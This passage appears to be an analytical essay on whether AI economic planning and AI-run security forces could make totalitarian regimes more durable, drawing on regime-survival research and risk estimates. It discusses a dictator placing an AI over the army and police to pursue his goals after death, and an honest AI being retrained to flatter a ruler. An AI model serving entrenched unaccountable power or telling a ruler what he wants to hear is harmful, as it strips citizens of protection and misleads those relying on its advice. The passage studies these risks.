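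Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led ones end sooner. If an AI planner let a leader ignore his party, it might therefore weaken the regime after his death, even if it made him safer while he lived.

A working plan could have its largest effect on what a ruler's successors do. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian rule has ended either in military defeat or because new leaders loosened it, knowing that freer countries were doing better. Deng Xiaoping's reforms fit this account of loosening well, although they did not end the regime, since his party stayed in power. A working plan might make the comparison with freer countries less unfavorable and so preserve state control of the economy for longer,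 even if it did little to keep any particular group in power.

### Could such rule last for centuries?

In a later version of the 80,000 Hours article, Stephen Clare asks whether AI could make totalitarian rule permanent. Totalitarian regimes have ended through war, internal resistance and succession problems. AI might give one state an overwhelming military lead and let the state detect resistance before it spread. A dictator could also put an AI in charge of the army and police, with instructions to keep pursuing his goals. Copies of the AI and error-correcting software could keep those goals from changing after he died.

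Clare puts the chance that this becomes technically possible over roughly the next century at 25 percent, the chance that someone then tries it at 25 percent, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 5 percent. The combined chance is about 0.3 percent, though he is very uncertain about all three numbers. Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least that long. He lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, because a country surrounded by freer ones is compared with them and has to compete with them. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, thinks it considerably more likely than Clare does that a totalitarian regime will control a substantial part of humanity's future, and suggests that they may disagree about how strongly other countries would work to prevent it.

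To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a chance of falling in any one year below 0.07 percent. Monarchy, the longest-lasting type of regime in the data of Geddes and colleagues, has had a yearly chance of about 2 percent. Better economic planning would not lower the risk that far. An AI that could defeat every army and conspiracy might, but a ruler who had one could enforce his will whether or not he planned the economy.

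### How central control could make a regime fragile

A planned economy can do well on average and still be more likely to suffer a disaster. Suppose 1,000 farming companies each choose a wheat variety every year, with a 5 percent chance that it fails. If the failures are independent, the country loses about 5 percent of its wheat each year and almost never more than 8 percent. Now suppose an AI planner picks one variety for everyone each year, with a 1 percent chance of failure. The country loses less wheat on average, but it has a 26 percent chance of losing at least one entire harvest over thirty years. A careful planner would plant several varieties, but a flaw in how it judged them could spoil every choice at once. Private farms would face a similar danger if they all took advice from the same AI model.

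The ruler can also make mistakes that the planner has to carry out. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that many long-serving autocrats surround themselves with yes-men, lose touch with the public and become prone to errors. An honest AI could tell such a ruler that his policy was failing, as the defence minister Peng Dehuai told Mao. But the ruler could have the AI retrained to agree with him, which is easier than replacing a minister. Some owners in a market economy might quietly ignore a foolish campaign, but nobody at the factory could do so in a fully automated command economy.

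The regime would also depend on whoever controlled the AI, whether a foreign supplier or the ruler's own engineers. In August 1991, when senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, some officers refused to move against the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines that obeyed anyone with the right password would not have refused, so plotters who had the password could have used them against the parliament.

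Citizens might gain little if a regime fell in this way. Geddes and colleagues find that more than half of autocratic breakdowns led to another autocracy. Democracy followed nearly three-quarters of breakdowns caused by elections or rule changes by insiders, but fewer than one in five of those caused by coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions. After 1991, Russia's new leaders sold off state firms partly because Soviet planning had stopped working. A usurper who captured a working AI planner would not have that reason to sell.
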